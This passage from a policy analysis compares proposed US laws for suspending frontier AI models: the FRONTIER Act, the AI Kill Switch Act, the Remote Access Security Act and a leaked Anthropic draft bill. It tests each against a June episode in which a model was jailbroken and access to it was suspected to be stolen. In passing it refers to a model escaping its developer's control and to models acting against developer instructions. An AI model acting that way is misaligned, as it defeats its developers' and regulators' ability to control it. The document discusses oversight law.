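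A developer would have little access to a judge in the first weeks. No court could review a provisional order until there was a final one, except to hear a claim that the section itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. It is doubtful whether that exception covers a company that accepts the law but says an official used it to punish criticism, the argument that won in San Francisco in August. Until the final order, such a company would depend on a hearing run by the department that issued the provisional one.

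In return, the bill would limit what the government can do by other routes. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The clause explicitly covers the president, makes any other such action unenforceable and lets the developer sue to stop it. A president who ignored it would be acting against Congress's expressed will, where presidential power is weakest in Justice Jackson's scheme.

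### Anthropic's draft and its critics

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the 37-page draft does not name the company, has an empty findings section and puts most of the penalties and time limits in brackets. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has since acknowledged the draft as a translation of the company's policy proposals.

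Anthropic's leaked draft bill uses almost the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The large difference is that a court would decide whether to suspend a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a single federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

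Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, gives the fullest criticism of the draft. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators who had examined the model, and would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it does not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

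Both bills rely on outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger. The government would license these evaluators under the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft they could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. But the draft is stricter about which models it covers, with a computing-power threshold one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and Hashim says its provisions on companies' security and automated AI research are better.

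Both bills would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which would displace much of the recent legislation in California, New York and Illinois. Neither would affect state child-safety laws. Anthropic's draft goes further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. It also would not let Commerce set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could tighten the rules later.

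*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino defended the draft. He said the thresholds came from California law and that Anthropic was open to changing them. He promised a revision to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He argued that the power to block models "should be guarded against abuse" and that courts already act quickly on urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. But he accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

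Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take the model down first and argue afterwards. He added that the Fable 5 case had shown the government could already do this in practice, but only in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". He would prefer a formal order that the company could quickly challenge in court.

Anthropic's draft looks like a reaction to the events of June, and Hashim attributes it to Anthropic protecting itself after a "capricious" executive had targeted it. That motive does not make the concern wrong, but the draft falls short of what Anthropic had asked for earlier. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) listed evaluator licensing among the functions Congress might take over from the states, and it wanted any limit on state law to be narrow. The draft would limit state law without creating the licensing.

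### The June facts under each proposal

Suppose each proposal had been in force on 12 June. The government is known to have had Amazon's report of a jailbreak and a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. There was no known attack using Fable 5.

| Proposal | Could officials have stopped Fable 5? | How fast? | On what evidence? | With what appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Yes, for foreign users, once BIS had written the rules | Same day | A determination that use "could pose a serious risk" | The same narrow claims as now |
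| AI Kill Switch Act | Almost certainly not | At once, but only after an incident | A loss of control or similar incident that has already happened | Reconsideration within about a week; D.C. Circuit |
| FRONTIER Act | Perhaps for some weeks; a final order is doubtful | Same day, with written reasons for the urgency | A preliminary determination, then a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Departmental hearing; court only after a final order |
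| Anthropic's draft | Probably not | As fast as a judge would act | Proof to a judge of an imminent risk on a similar scale | A judge decides before the model goes offline |

If the **Remote Access Security Act** had been law, it would have changed little about the evening of 12 June. Lutnick could have sent a similar letter, and Anthropic, still unable to tell foreigners from Americans, would probably have switched the models off for everyone. But the company would have lost its best legal argument, that remote use is not an export, and had to rely on free speech and due process.

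The **AI Kill Switch Act** would not cover the case. The bill deals mainly with what a model does against its developer's wishes, while a jailbreak is something a person does to a model. Officials might argue that a tricked model is "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer in a high-stakes setting, but the bill exempts structured testing, and Amazon's researchers found the flaw while stress-testing Fable 5. The bill would not cover a foreign group's stolen access to Mythos either, because the misconduct would be human.

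The bill also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year, and Fable 5 was three days old. If "such technology" means the particular model, the law would not cover any new model until at least the following year. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, and a court might read the phrase as covering a company's models in general.

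Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could probably have signed a provisional order that evening if he was willing to state in writing that Fable 5 presented an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The basis would have been Sacks's argument that the jailbreak opened the way to a cyberweapon. The order could have named categories of people, so Lutnick could have kept the model available to the defenders in Project Glasswing. He would also have had to describe any repair that would remove the danger, so Anthropic would have known from the first night what it had to fix.

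Anthropic could have applied that same evening to have the order lifted, with an answer due by 26 June, and for a hearing, with a decision due by 12 July. One provision of the bill disregards dangerous information that is publicly available from other sources, but AI models of this kind don't count as such sources, so pointing to Kimi K2.7 at the hearing would not have helped. Anthropic's comparison with other models would have been relevant to another provision, which requires the model's help with a weapon to be "not publicly available". A final order based on a few minor flaws and one demonstration would have been hard to defend. But the real recall ended on 30 June, and if a provisional order had also ended that day, no court could have reviewed it before then.

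Lutnick might also have avoided the FRONTIER Act altogether. Its exclusivity clause covers restrictions imposed wholly or in substantial part because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but in his letter he cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. Anthropic would have replied that Sacks had publicly explained the order as a response to a dangerous product. The sponsors could close this gap by naming ECRA in the clause.

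Under **Anthropic's draft**, government lawyers would have had to take Amazon's report to a judge and prove a danger far larger than anything Amazon had demonstrated. The judge would also have had to take the model's hundreds of millions of users into account. However, Cimino wrote that the proposed power "doesn't replace" export controls, while Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. If Cimino is right, Lutnick could still have sent the same letter without going to court.

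### What could pass, and when

Unfinished bills die when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The Remote Access Security Act was still with the Senate Banking Committee as of PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, sources said the only safety bill with a chance before 2027 was one that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). The senators later came close to proposing it, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026).

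The annual defence bill is the most likely vehicle this year, because Congress passes one every year and members attach other measures to it. Mike Lawler, the Republican sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, has tried this route at least once. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) shows him offering the act's text in June 2026, apparently for the defence bill. He had offered it to an earlier bill in September 2025, evidently without success, since the House passed it separately four months later. The Washington Sun reported that on 3 December Congress was weighing stricter chip controls for this year's defence bill. CyberScoop had earlier reported that the Chip Security Act, which it describes as a kill switch for the chips themselves, was gaining support for inclusion. Controls on chips alone would not settle whether BIS can restrict remote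 access to a model.

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, House Democrats had already begun preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power. Lieu is one of the two members leading the effort. Even if no bill passes, such a committee could demand the analysis behind the June directive, which BIS has never published.

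A bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. This favours the Remote Access Security Act, which would give his administration clearer power over remote access and won far more than two-thirds of the House vote in January. The FRONTIER Act would take away his freedom to act by other means, and he has said he opposes robust regulation. A new Congress could attach the FRONTIER Act's limits to something he wants, such as the remote-access power.
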